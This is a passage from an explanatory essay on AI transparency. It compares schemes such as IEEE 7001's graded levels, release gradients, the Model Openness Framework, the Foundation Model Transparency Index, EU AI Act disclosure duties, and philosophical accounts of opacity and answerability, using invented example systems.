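A critic could object that social transparency stretches the word "transparency" too far. Society has an interest in who is liable for the triage program's mistakes, how patients can complain, whether the hospital consulted its nurses and how it chose the vendor. If all of this counts as transparency, the word covers AI governance in general and loses its specific meaning. The researchers leave themselves open to this objection, since *Three Levels* lists "governance" among its keywords and Larsson and colleagues call transparency "a form of governance".

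Stretching the term this far could also do harm. A hospital might set up an ethics board and call itself transparent without disclosing anything new. The *Four Facets* chapter itself discusses "transparency washing", in which attention to transparency distracts from more basic questions about who holds power.

The paper contains two replies. The first is that the word's meaning had already widened, as the seven points in the report to the European Parliament show, so a name that reflects this is clearer. That is a good reason to drop "algorithmic" as the general label, but it does not show that "transparency" is the right word for everything that remains.

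The second reply is better. In the *Four Facets* chapter, the law balances transparency against trade secrets, privacy and security, so transparency is only one of the interests that governance has to weigh. This suggests, although the researchers do not say so themselves, that transparency includes telling people how the hospital governs the program but not the governing itself. Secretly giving someone the power to switch the program off may make it safer, but people outside learn nothing, whereas publishing that person's name makes the hospital more transparent. Similarly, the ethics board adds no transparency until it reports its findings.

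Social transparency also needs a limit on which facts count. ISO/IEC treats an organisation's transparency as relevant only in so far as its principles and processes affect the AI system. Under this limit, the hospital's rules for overruling the program would count but its catering contract would not. This is a little too strict for the social level, which should also include the program's effects on the hospital, such as changes to nurses' work.

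Mei and colleagues avoid the objection by treating transparency about a system's wider setting as separate from transparency about the system itself. Yet they also hold that users need to know the organisation's overall goals to have an honest understanding of the system. Like Haresamudram and colleagues, they would therefore want Anna to be able to find out whether the hospital bought the program to treat urgent cases sooner or to employ fewer nurses. The two groups differ only over whether to classify that information as part of AI transparency or as something separate.

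## Grades of transparency for different audiences

Unlike ISO/IEC 12792, IEEE 7001 grades systems, with a separate grade for each of five audiences. IEEE (2022), an international association of engineers, published the standard in March 2022 after about five years of work, and still lists it as active. The standard applies to robots and to software such as chatbots and medical diagnosis programs. One failure IEEE has in mind is a credit-scoring mistake that leads to someone being refused a loan, as could happen to Anna.

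### Honest information that reaches someone

Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) explain the draft in *IEEE P7001*. Winfield chaired the group that wrote it. They define transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder, so making information available is not enough if the stakeholder never receives it. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of something the system did, and presented in a form and at a level of detail that are meaningful to the stakeholder.

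The drafters chose "honest" to exclude false or deceptive information. By August 2021 the draft used "truthful" instead. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) used that draft to study designers' views and found that the published standard had no significant changes relevant to the study.

Honesty and truthfulness can differ. In an interview, one designer imagined a malicious engineer who has three or four reasons for refusing a loan and tells the applicant only the most offensive one. That explanation is true, but it may mislead the applicant about what mattered most. It is not honest in the drafters' sense, though it might count as truthful.

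The standard names five stakeholder groups. Users and the general public are non-experts, and the other three are experts. The table gives some of the requirements from the drafters' worked examples.

| Group | What the group needs to find out | Examples of requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Users | What the system is doing and why | Level 1: a manual |
| General public and bystanders | Whether they are dealing with a machine, and what it records | Level 1: the system identifies itself as a machine. Level 2: public information on what data it stores and why |
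| Safety certifiers | Whether the system is safe and fit for its purpose | Level 2: descriptions of the system and of how its makers validated it. Level 3: a simulation of the system |
| Accident investigators | What led to an accident | Level 1: a recording device |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | What to tell a court or an insurer | Level 1: certified quality management. Level 2: an ethical risk assessment. Level 3: procedures for ethical governance. Level 4: full audit trails |

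Each group has a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most that is achievable). Each level is a requirement that a system either demonstrably meets or doesn't. The drafters set level 1 at what people could expect of a well-designed system at the time. The higher levels are more demanding, and some required more than engineers could yet build.

### Five levels for users

The 2021 article describes the user levels for robots. Schor and colleagues quote the later wording, which covers all systems and adds a description of level 5.

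| Level | 2021 article, for robots | Later wording, for all systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Little or no transparency |
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot behaves in different circumstances | Accessible information, including scenarios and general principles of operation |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A brief, immediate explanation of the latest activity |
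| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | A brief, immediate explanation of what the system does in a given situation |
| 5 | Not defined | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context |

The standard's appendix recommends levels 1 to 3 for the users of a credit-scoring system. Anna's lender could meet level 1 with a page of worked examples and level 2 with a simulator that lets her try out invented applicants. For level 3, it would have to tell her why it had just turned her down.

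A system can meet any of these five levels without meeting the lower ones. For example, a designer may offer the simulation of level 2 in place of the manual of level 1, or offer both. This allows 2⁵ = 32 possible results, while a cumulative scale from 0 to 5 has only six. Readers therefore can't tell from the description "at level 4 for users" whether a robot comes with a manual.

According to the standard, each successive level is typically harder to provide. The levels are thus ranked mainly by engineering effort, and level 4 can rank above level 1 even if it does not include level 1. A higher level does not necessarily help the user understand more.

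Even as a ranking of effort, the standard's scale does not quite match designers' views. Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who build automated systems, of whom 31 or 32 rated each level. The share who called a level somewhat or extremely difficult was 19% for level 1, 50% for level 2, 35% for level 3, 39% for level 4 and 81% for level 5. These designers found level 1 easiest and level 5 hardest, as the standard does, but they found level 2 harder than levels 3 and 4. The sample is small, and most respondents worked in Europe.

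In 2021 the drafters thought that robots able to answer the "why" and "what if" questions of levels 3 and 4 were beyond the state of the art. Chatbots based on language models now answer both fluently, but the answers meet these levels only if they are true. The hard part is now showing that they are, which is as difficult here as it is for level 2 of the SAT model.

### Five levels for accident investigators

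The levels for investigators, again in the 2021 version for robots, are cumulative.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident, and can play it back |
| 2 | A log, with dates and times, of sensor inputs, users' commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | The log follows an existing open or industry standard and also records high-level decisions |
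| 4 | The log also records the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | The designers also give investigators tools for visualising the log |

Suppose a delivery robot hits a cyclist. At level 2, investigators could see from the log that the robot turned left at 14:03:07. At level 3, they could also see that it had decided to overtake, and at level 4, that it had mistaken the cyclist for a parked bicycle. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the same problem in driverless cars whose simple event recorders showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why.

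For investigators, a higher level means more transparency, because anyone who has the level 4 log also has everything that level 3 requires. The same holds for most of the other groups. The investigators' levels are nested grades, whereas the users' levels are closer to kinds of help, roughly ordered by difficulty.

In 2021 no published logging standard existed for robots in general, so most of them could not reach level 3. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) drafted one in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, modelled on aircraft flight recorders. The draft includes a field for each decision and its reason, but this field is optional, as are those for cameras, microphones and movements. In a record of the robot's operation, only the robot's clock time and a checksum (a number used to detect changes in the data) are required. A robot could therefore follow the draft and still fall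 short of level 3, which requires logging decisions as well as using a standard format.

The recorder also overwrites its oldest records when it is full. One that holds 400 records and writes one a second would keep less than seven minutes of history, so an investigator who wants to see the hour before an accident needs a recorder that has more storage or writes less often.

Requirements for different groups can also conflict. The recorder is meant to take data from the robot without ever affecting it. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* points out that a robot would break this rule if it consulted its own recorder to answer a user who asked, "Why did you just do that?"

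### RoboTED's five grades

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the standard with RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear. It has cameras for eyes and recognises faces, holds conversations through a chatbot in the cloud, and shuffles and crawls on motorised limbs. An earlier risk assessment found that a child might become addicted to the bear or believe it cared for them, and that both child and parents might trust it too much. It also found that the bear kept no log, which would make an accident almost impossible to investigate. The transparency assessment assumes the designers have since added a recorder.

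| Group | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents explains the bear's use and risks. Parents and children also have an interactive online guide |
| General public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it powers up or wakes |
| Certifiers | 2 | The bear is certified under a European standard for electric toys, and certifiers can see how its makers validated it |
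| Investigators | 2 | The recorder logs sensor inputs, commands and movements |
| Lawyers | 2 | They can obtain the ethical risk assessment |

Without the recorder, the bear would have scored 0 for investigators, and its other four results would have been the same. The standard treats the groups as independent because a log does not help a parent learn how to use the bear, and an investigator cannot use a manual to find out what happened on a particular day.

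Adding up the grades would lose this information. If we count only the highest level for users, RoboTED scores 9 out of 25. A bear with level 5 for lawyers, level 4 for investigators and nothing for anyone else would also score 9, even though its owners would not have a manual.

Some profiles can be ranked without adding up their levels. The drafters' second example is a planned vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals, from an invented company, nextVac. Its specification calls for levels 1 and 2 for users and the public, level 3 for certifiers and investigators, and level 4 for lawyers. The vacuum cleaner matches or beats the bear for every group and beats it for four, so on this standard it would be more transparent however the groups were weighted. If the bear gained a truthful "why did you just do that?" function, the vacuum cleaner would no longer match or beat it for every group, and the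 ranking would again depend on the weights.

RoboTED's profile describes the transparency the bear has, which isn't necessarily what it should have. The drafters justify stopping at level 3 for the vacuum cleaner's investigators on the grounds that the machine has few behaviours and doesn't learn. That reasoning doesn't apply to a bear with a chatbot. If the bear told a child something frightening, the level 2 log might contain the child's question and the bear's movements, but not why the chatbot answered as it did. The toy seems to need the higher levels more than the vacuum cleaner does, although a fuller log would also store more of the child's private conversations.

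### Why one level for one group is enough

A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for at least one group. If each of the five groups had a single grade from 0 to 5, there would be 6⁵ = 7,776 possible profiles, and all but the one with five zeros would comply.

This is a low bar for a standard whose general principle, according to IEEE, is that it should always be possible to understand why and how a system behaved as it did. A triage program with a short manual for nurses would comply even if it kept no log and patients had no way to find out that the hospital used it.

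IEEE 7001 sets no common pass mark for transparency. Its drafters reasonably argue that the right level depends on the harm a system could do, and that a single mark would be either too strict for a program that recommends music or too lax for a car's autopilot. They leave the choice of level to a separate ethical risk assessment. They also consider it misleading to say only that a system "is compliant", and want organisations to report the whole profile of five grades. Advertisers prefer one word to five grades, so a buyer should treat "complies with IEEE 7001" as a reason to ask for the profile.

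### Limits of the standard

Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that the standard offers no detailed advice on how to build the features it requires. They were unsure whether a system is transparent if people can inspect every part of it but not understand how it behaves as a whole, as with a deep neural network. They also debated whether a raw log is enough or whether people need an explanation, which can introduce errors of its own. They found it hard to decide what to require of a system without knowing what people would want the transparency for.

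Designers noticed the last difficulty too. Schor and colleagues interviewed 22 of the people they had surveyed, and showed each of them one level (1, 2 or 3) and one scenario from the standard, about either credit scoring or online video moderation. Four thought the level was appropriate for the scenario, eleven thought it was appropriate under certain conditions, and seven thought it was not. One said that general information about how a credit scoring system works would only frustrate rejected applicants, who need to know how to improve their chances.

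Another designer tried to test a system against level 1 by asking whether it had provided accessible information, but gave up because the answer depends on who the users are and what they need to know. That is a serious problem for levels that are supposed to be measurable. But the interviews recorded the opinions of designers, most of whom did not use standards for this kind of work. They did not test whether users understood a system better at a higher level.

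The standard also does not cover information passed from one system to another, such as between two companies' AI agents. It does cover the parts within a single system.

### Who gets the model itself

IEEE 7001 grades what people can learn about a system that exists or is still being designed. A company that develops a general-purpose model must also decide who may use the model, who may have its weights and who may see how it was made.

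In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the AI policy researcher Irene Solaiman arranges the options from closed to open:

1. **Fully closed:** nobody outside the organisation can use the model.
2. **Gradual or staged:** the organisation releases it in steps.
3. **Hosted:** people use the model through the organisation's own website or app.
4. **Cloud or API access:** outside developers can send the model inputs from their own programs and collect its outputs.
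5. **Downloadable:** anyone can obtain the weights and run the model on their own computers.
6. **Fully open:** the training data, code and documentation are public as well.

Greater openness lets more people study a model but gives the developer less control over misuse. Staged release fits awkwardly into this order because it describes a timetable, while the other steps describe a form of access. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages during 2019, beginning with a small version, but anyone could download the weights released at each stage.

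The two most open steps cover very different packages. The Model Openness Framework, which Matt White and colleagues proposed in 2024, divides them further. It has three classes, and Class I is the most open.

| Class | What the developer must release |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | The architecture, the final weights and basic documentation, including evaluation results and descriptions of the model and its data |
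| II, Open Tooling | Also the code for training, running and evaluating the model |
| I, Open Science | Also the training data, the code that prepared them, a research paper and weights saved during training |

The classes are nested, and every component needs an open licence. If a company publishes weights but forbids certain uses of them, the model does not reach even Class III, although an engineer can learn as much from those weights as from freely licensed ones. The framework therefore grades the freedom to use and change a model as well as the ability to inspect it.

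It is easier to check that a document exists than to check that it is any good. Many developers describe a model in a short document called a model card. Smith and colleagues cite an audit of more than 32,000 model cards that found the information uneven and often lacking.

### What a score out of 100 hides

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers started in 2023, grades companies by what they disclose about their main model. Its 100 indicators, each worth one point, cover what goes into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and its distribution and use. The researchers use reports that companies prepare for them, or public documents if a company doesn't supply a report. The 2025 edition scored thirteen companies.

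| Company | Score | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | DeepSeek | 32 |
| Writer | 72 | Meta | 31 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Alibaba | 26 |
| Anthropic | 46 | Mistral | 18 |
| Google | 41 | Midjourney | 14 |
| Amazon | 39 | xAI | 14 |
| OpenAI | 35 | | |

The average is about 41, down 17 points since 2024. Smith and colleagues cite the fall as evidence that companies have not improved. Some of it may have other causes. For 2025, the researchers scored a different set of companies and revised the indicators, so a company that disclosed as much as before could have lost points.

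The scores also show that disclosure is separate from access. DeepSeek and Meta let people download the weights of the models assessed but scored lower than Anthropic and Google, which kept theirs private. An engineer can do far more with DeepSeek's model when examining a network's internal workings, but someone who wants to know how a company tested its model for risks may learn more from Anthropic.

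Because every indicator counts for one point, companies with the same total can disclose information that is useful to different people. For example, two developers might each score 40, one with 30 points for facts about its data, labour and computing, and the other with 30 for facts about how people use its model and what happens when it causes harm. A novelist who suspects that a model was trained on her books would find the first developer's disclosures more useful, while a hospital would prefer the second's. Both would learn more from the individual indicators than from the total. A point shows only that a company has disclosed something, and the index does not check whether it is true.

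### Different information for different recipients in EU law

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give different information to different recipients. It does not give transparency a numerical score. Suppose the vendor of Anna's triage program builds a new language model into it.

| Recipient | What the model's developer must provide | For the triage program |
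|---|---|---|
| The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Technical documentation, including the design, training process, computing power and energy use | An official could check how the developer trained and tested the model |
| Companies that build the model into their own systems | What the model can and cannot do, and what they need in order to integrate it | The vendor could learn that the model handles medical abbreviations badly |
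| The public | A summary of the content used for training | Anna could see which kinds of data, and which large websites, the developer drew on |

The authorities get the most information and must keep it confidential. The public's summary is mainly meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights, a different purpose from that of the information the vendor receives. Anna would learn almost nothing from it about how the model processes a nurse's notes. For that, she would depend on the vendor or the hospital to pass on what they had learned.

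Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights, architecture and instructions for use, do not have to prepare the first two sets of documents unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. They must still publish the summary of training content. The exemption is based on the assumption that people who have the model can find out much of what the documents would have told them. That is plausible for the model's behaviour, which the vendor can test, but nobody can work out from the weights how much energy the training used.

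### What an outside evaluator sees

A company can also give a few outsiders much more information than it gives the public. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it allowed METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to read the model's full written reasoning on some tasks. Ordinary users see only summaries of that reasoning. OpenAI also gave METR information about how it had trained and evaluated the model, and METR used this information to judge whether its own test results were reliable.

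Solaiman's gradient puts GPT-5 at a single level, as a model available through an app or an API. But METR and an ordinary subscriber had quite different access to it, so a grade of access, like a grade in IEEE 7001, needs to be tied to a particular audience.

The public benefits from such access only through what the evaluator is free to publish. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5 before it appeared. Readers could learn METR's conclusions and some of the evidence, but they could not tell whether the review had removed anything important.

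### Does more disclosure bring more understanding?

The Transparency Index gives a company more points for disclosing more, and the Model Openness Framework puts its models in a higher class. Both would be poor guides to how well people understand a system if the extra information confused them.

Disclosing more information can leave an audience less informed. Suppose a hospital's ten-page guide to its triage program includes a page warning that the program underrates heart attacks in women. A nurse with time to read ten pages will see the warning. If the vendor then adds 190 pages of accurate technical detail and the nurse reads ten pages at random, the chance of seeing the warning falls to 5%. Schor and colleagues cite research that calls this the transparency paradox, in which the sheer availability of information produces opacity.

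Defenders of disclosure can reply that the vendor arranged the information badly, and that the nurse would have been fine with the warning on page one and the other 199 pages behind it. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) proposes a design of this kind for a program that rates writing. The user first sees only the overall rating, can press a button for a brief explanation in ordinary language, and can then ask for more. The idea came from watching users, some of whom still had questions after seeing how much each word contributed to the rating. No single explanation would have suited everyone, because one long enough for these users would have overwhelmed others.

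This reply deals with overload, but it lets the company choose what goes on the first page. A nurse who reads only "based on 400,000 patients" has no reason to press the button that leads to the warning about women. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) offers a better test of that page, borrowed from the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation. The page passes if it gives the right amount of information, and if that information is true, relevant and presented in a way that helps people understand it. Longer documents can gain points on an index but fail this test because they include too much information or irrelevant information.

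Disclosure can also be useful even if most people learn nothing from it. No parent will read RoboTED's log, but after an accident an investigator might find the cause in it, and the parents would benefit. Technical documents that only an authority reads can help the public in the same way. This argument supports disclosure to people with the time and skill to use it, but not the idea that a company with a higher score has a better-informed public.

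Finding out whether the public is better informed requires asking people what they understand. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, lists making information accessible and evaluating whether users adequately understand the system, including its limitations, as separate tasks for an organisation. Anna's lender could ask 100 rejected applicants what would most improve their chances, before and after lengthening its explanation. If 60 answered correctly before and 45 after, the lender should go back to the shorter version, even if that lowered its score on a disclosure index.

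## The same systems under every classification

A longer explanation can raise a lender's disclosure score while its applicants learn less. Schemes that measure different things will often disagree in this way, and the disagreements are easiest to see when every scheme is applied to the same systems. The following four are invented:

- **The secret score.** A lender adds up points for six plain facts, such as an applicant's income and missed payments. It set the points with logistic regression. Applicants see only "approved" or "refused".
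- **The open language model.** A research institute has published a model with seven billion weights under an open licence, along with the code, training data, documentation, research paper and weights saved during training.
- **The closed agent.** A company sells a loan-processing agent that runs on a large language model. Its screen shows a loan officer what the agent plans to do, its reasons and what it expects to happen. The company discloses nothing about the model, and nobody has tested whether the displayed reasons are the real ones.
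- **The anonymous tree.** An insurer uses a decision tree to choose which claims to investigate. It has published the tree, which has seven questions, three of them on any path. However, it calls the inputs V1 to V5 and doesn't say what they stand for.

The first five rows of the table apply to a person who has the model available. The other rows depend on what the owner shows or releases.

| Scheme | Secret score | Open language model | Closed agent | Anonymous tree |
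|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton: simulatability | Yes: a person can add six numbers | No: billions of operations per word | No: same reason | Yes: three questions per decision |
| Lipton: decomposability | Yes: each input and its points make sense | No: single weights have no plain meaning | No: same reason | No: nobody outside knows what the inputs mean |
| Lipton: algorithmic transparency (training) | Yes: logistic regression normally has one best solution | No: training guarantees no unique solution | No: same reason | No answer: the insurer hasn't said how it trained the tree |
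| Nested levels | Highest | None | None | Lowest: small, but with unreadable inputs |
| Creel's three forms | Lender's engineers can have all three | Engineers can study the code and runs, but the learned algorithm is mostly unknown | Same, for the company's engineers only | Algorithm known; knowledge of runs depends on the insurer's records |
| SAT model | No answer: no agent reports to an operator | No answer: weights have no screen | Levels 1 and 3; level 2 only if the reasons are real | No answer: no agent reports to an operator |
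| Algorithm, interaction, society | Outsiders learn nothing at any level | Algorithm; the rest depends on who uses the model and how | Interaction | Part of the algorithm level |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | No items | Many model and dataset items | Some system items | A few model items |
| IEEE 7001, for users | 0 | No answer until someone builds a product with it | 3, if the explanations are honest | 0 or 1, depending on whether an unlabelled tree counts as accessible information |
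| Gradient of release | No answer: not generative AI | Fully open | Hosted | No answer: not generative AI |
| Model Openness Framework | No class | Class I | No class | No class: no documentation |

Seven of the 44 cells have no answer, which is different from a low grade. The SAT model describes what an agent shows the person supervising it. Nobody supervises the secret score in that way, so placing the score at "level 0" would be a mistake. The table omits the Foundation Model Transparency Index because the index grades companies.

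### Why no single scale can keep both rankings

The secret score ranks above the open language model on simulatability, because a person can calculate the score in under a minute but could not work through the language model in a lifetime. The language model ranks higher on disclosure, because the institute has released everything the Model Openness Framework asks for, while the lender has released nothing.

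Suppose that a single ordered scale kept both rankings.

1. The secret score is above the language model on simulatability, so the scale must place it higher.
2. The language model is above the secret score on disclosure, so the scale must place it higher.
3. Two systems cannot each be higher than the other, so no such scale exists.

The proof works for any number of steps, and the steps don't have to be numbers. A tie doesn't resolve the conflict, because it loses both rankings. A weighted average doesn't resolve it either, because choosing the weights amounts to choosing which ranking to discard.

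A profile reports several grades side by side and so avoids the contradiction.

| | Simulatable | Disclosure of the model | Screen for an operator | Decomposable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret score | Yes | None | No | Yes |
| Open language model | No | Full | No | No |
| Closed agent | No | None | Yes | No |
| Anonymous tree | Yes | Partial | No | No |

One system outranks another on a profile if it is at least as high in every column and higher in at least one. The first two columns alone rank four of the six possible pairs. The tree outranks the secret score, and all three other systems outrank the agent. Adding the operator's screen removes the three rankings that involve the agent, and adding decomposability removes the last one. The full profile therefore ranks none of the six pairs, and adding more columns could not restore any of the four rankings.

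The profile keeps each separate ranking, so a buyer who cares only about the first two columns can ignore the others and recover the four comparisons. The profile does not identify which system is "most transparent".

### Which disagreements are real

To find out whether two schemes conflict, we can replace the disputed word with each scheme's definition and check whether both claims could be true of the same system.

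Some disagreements between classifications are only differences in terminology. "Algorithmic transparency" refers to training for Lipton, to prediction for Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, and to the whole AI system for Haresamudram and colleagues. Similarly, Creel's structural transparency concerns code, while Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, use "structural" for the steps of a decision process and the flow of information between them. They point out that their sense is often closer to Creel's functional transparency.

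Even "transparency" has two nearly opposite meanings. Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, distinguish reflective transparency, which lets people see into a technology, from transparency-in-use, which lets them see through it to their task. A driver who follows a navigation app without thinking about the app has transparency-in-use, but may have no idea why it chose this road. Reflective transparency has three types in their account:

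- **Information transparency** covers matters such as algorithms and training data.
- **Material transparency** covers hardware, energy and the labour behind a system.
- **Transformational transparency** covers how using a system changes the user, for example by weakening a driver's ability to find the way alone.

The open language model offers a lot of the first type. It offers the second only if the institute has also reported details such as its energy use. Publishing a model reveals little about the third.

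Seeing into a system and seeing through it can interfere with each other. A navigation app that justified its route at every junction would distract the driver. Andrada and colleagues argue that the same app can explain its route while the driver plans the trip and remain unobtrusive on the road. They recommend that AI systems people use constantly allow some of both, because people need to use a technology fluently and also to reconsider how they use it.

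Two claims about whether anyone could ever understand a system that learns from data also appear to conflict, but they could both be true of the open language model. Andrada and colleagues allow that such systems may be fully transparent in principle, but the observer they allow for could be a mind superior to any human's. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* describes virtually all systems trained on large datasets as opaque in principle, meaning that humans could not understand them.

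Other schemes use different criteria, and their results are compatible. The closed agent reaches none of the nested levels, but its screen may give a loan officer useful forecasts. Greif uses the philosopher Florian Boge's terms to separate two questions that people often treat as one. A model is h-opaque if an observer can't see how it operates, and w-opaque if the observer can't see what it represents. The anonymous tree is w-opaque but not h-opaque. Anyone can follow its three questions, but nobody outside the company can tell whether V3 is the size of a claim or the claimant's age.

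Greif argues that knowing how a computer model operates does not usually settle what it represents. Models whose designers intend some of the computations to resemble the thing modelled, such as certain models of how the brain processes information, are a partial exception. The elements of most computer models, like letters of the alphabet, do not represent anything on their own. The same operations could serve a model of the weather or of loan repayments, so someone interpreting the model needs information from outside it. For the tree, a list of five names would be enough. No such list exists for a deep network, because the network formed its own features during training. Research on circuit tracing partly supports Greif, because researchers name a network's features by checking which texts activate them, and those texts are outside the network.

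A few conflicts remain after the test. On Lipton's definitions, the anonymous tree is simulatable but not decomposable, whereas Barredo Arrieta and colleagues hold that every simulatable model is decomposable. If simulatability also required readable inputs, the levels would stay nested, but people would still have to choose between the definitions. The choice matters here because the nested scale puts this tree in the same class as one with a million formulas, which nobody could check by hand.

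Definitions also differ on whether transparency requires understanding. Hayes, van de Poel and Steen require information to be available, accessible, understandable and relevant. ISO/IEC requires only that stakeholders receive relevant information, and Brännström and colleagues deliberately leave understanding out of their definition. If the lender sent every applicant a correct statistical derivation of the score, the system would still not be transparent to most of them under the first definition, but it could be under the other two. If a law required the lender to be "transparent", a court would have to decide which definition applied.

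### Where the schemes agree

Schemes that assess the same aspect of a system mostly give the same result. In the table, both large networks lack something under every scheme that covers a model's workings, while the secret score lacks nothing under any of them. Both schemes for released models put the open language model in their top class. Of the four systems, simulatability and the nested levels differ only on the anonymous tree.

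None of the schemes grades a system on how good its decisions are. If the lender replaced its six facts with six that predict repayment more accurately, the secret score's column would stay the same.

Most schemes also refer to some person or audience. IEEE 7001 obviously does, and even Lipton's simulatability depends on what "a person" can do in reasonable time. The release schemes are a partial exception, since they record what a developer has made available and not whether anyone can use it.

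### Property or relation?

The lender's analyst knows exactly how the secret score works and the applicants don't, so is the score opaque? Many philosophers answer that the question is incomplete. Their argument has three premises:

1. A system is opaque when something relevant about it is unknown.
2. Whatever is unknown is unknown to someone.
3. One person may know what another does not, although the system is the same for both.

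Opacity is therefore a relation between a system and a person. The philosopher Carlos Zednik states in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) that a computing system is opaque only to a particular agent, never in itself. Like most of this literature, the paper starts from Humphreys' definition of opacity as a person's ignorance of the relevant elements of a process.

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2019) refines that definition, calling a process opaque to people who can't access or can't survey all the steps that justify its result. This helps explain the reversal in the table. The secret score is opaque to applicants because they have no access to its steps, which they could easily survey. They have access to every step of the open language model but cannot survey them.

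One objection is that people often call systems opaque without saying to whom. Greif's distinction between two ways in which opacity depends on people suggests a reply. Opacity depends on what individuals know and consider relevant, and also on limits that all humans share. No human can step through seven billion weights in reasonable time, so for the open language model it hardly matters which person we have in mind. We can call the model opaque without saying to whom, just as we can call a mushroom poisonous without adding "to humans", even if slugs can eat it. This shorthand fails for the secret score, because people differ in what they can find out about it.

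In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) makes the harder objection that some opacity does not arise from anyone's limitations, does not change when those limitations change, and cannot be explained by them. For example, if the closed agent's software erases its record of each run after one second, nobody can find out an hour later what happened, however clever or well trained they are.

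The example shows that a system can be the sole cause of opacity. The remedy is then to change the software, since more staff training would not help. But the lost run is still unknown to people, so defenders of the relational view can accept this point about causes and keep their account of what opacity is. Alvarado's objection works better against theories that trace all opacity to human weakness.

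Although ISO/IEC calls transparency a "property of a system", its definition requires stakeholders to receive relevant information, so transparency depends on the stakeholders as well as the system.

The relational view seems right, and it has a practical advantage. If a lender must say to whom its score is transparent, it has to admit that the score is transparent only to its own analysts.

### Shallow, standard and deep opacity

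Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, also treats opacity as a relation, and sorts it by who lacks the knowledge and whether they could obtain it:

- **Shallow opacity:** the people affected don't know how a system reached its output, but the institution that uses it knows or could find out.
- **Standard opacity:** the experts don't know either.
- **Deep opacity:** the experts could not possibly find out, whatever efforts they made.

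The secret score is a clear case of shallow opacity, since the lender could end it by publishing the points. The anonymous tree is another, since the insurer knows what V1 means. The institute removed its language model's shallow opacity by publishing everything, but the standard opacity remains. The closed agent has both kinds, so disclosure would remove only the shallow opacity.

Müller thinks opacity matters because people who ask "why?" about a decision want a justification, and nobody can justify what they cannot know. The same applies to consent, because a person who agrees to the use of their data needs to know roughly what will follow.

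The first two types of opacity concern how a system reached an output, but Müller's examples of the third, deep opacity, concern what someone might one day extract from a set of data. Even the six facts behind the secret score raise this problem. If each fact has ten possible values, there are a million combinations. If 100,000 applicants were spread over them at random, about 90% would have a combination that nobody else shares. Real applicants would cluster more, but anyone who knew the six facts from elsewhere could still identify many of them after their names were removed. The lender cannot know what other data will become available, so it cannot promise that the file is anonymous.

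Müller acknowledges that this opacity is avoidable in some cases. In one method of collecting data, each respondent tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully on heads and at random on tails. With enough respondents, a statistician can estimate the overall pattern, but no single answer reliably reveals anything about the person who gave it. The term "deep" therefore fits data collected in the usual way better than data in general.

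### Transparency as answerable questions

If transparency is a relation, someone has to say which people count and what they need to know. Brännström and colleagues propose starting from roles, such as job candidate or appeals assessor. Each role has rights and duties that give rise to legitimate questions. A system is transparent to a role if it gives people in that role enough access to answer those questions.

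They distinguish two types of access. One is knowledge of how the process works, which a manual could supply. The other is access to what happened in particular cases, for example through logs. A candidate who asks "What criteria apply?" needs the first, and one who asks "What happened in my assessment?" needs the second. The definition counts only access provided to the role, so the lender would deserve no credit if an applicant learned the secret points from a leak.

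The researchers tried this out on a municipality that was considering an AI recruitment tool. The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. The researchers used internal documents and more than ten hours of interviews to model the hiring process, and judged whether people in five roles could answer 24 questions. They compared the existing process with three ways of adding the tool. It could filter out candidates who lacked a basic requirement, replace the staff's first round of scoring, or do that scoring and also decide who went on to the next stage. Three of the questions show how much the results varied.

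| Question | Without the tool | Tool filters | Tool ranks, staff choose | Tool chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter: does this candidate meet the criteria? | Answerable | Answerable | Partly | Blocked for candidates below the cut-off, partly for the rest |
| HR manager: which steps use personal data, and can we trace it? | Answerable | Answerable | Blocked | Blocked |
| Appeals assessor: did staff follow the procedure? | Blocked | Blocked | Partly | Partly |

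The tool was the same throughout, so giving it a single grade would have hidden these differences. The HR manager's question became impossible to answer because outside workers scored a minority of candidates by hand and the results did not show which ones. The assessor's position improved because staff had kept few records of their informal meetings. After the assessment, the municipality began to log informal decisions, and the provider had to disclose which candidates people had scored.

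This is one case, and the judgements in the table are the researchers' own. Brännström also co-owns the firm that carried out the paid assessment. Still, the two repairs suggest that the method can reveal fixable faults.

A critic could object that the result depends on the list of questions. If the lender decided that applicants may ask only "Was I refused?", its secret score would count as perfectly transparent to them. Brännström and colleagues reply that the questions should come from duties that existed before the AI system, such as equal treatment in hiring. Where the law is clear, as in the Austrian credit case, this prevents the lender from choosing its own questions. Where the law is unclear, people will disagree about who is entitled to know what, and the researchers accept that their framework cannot settle this.

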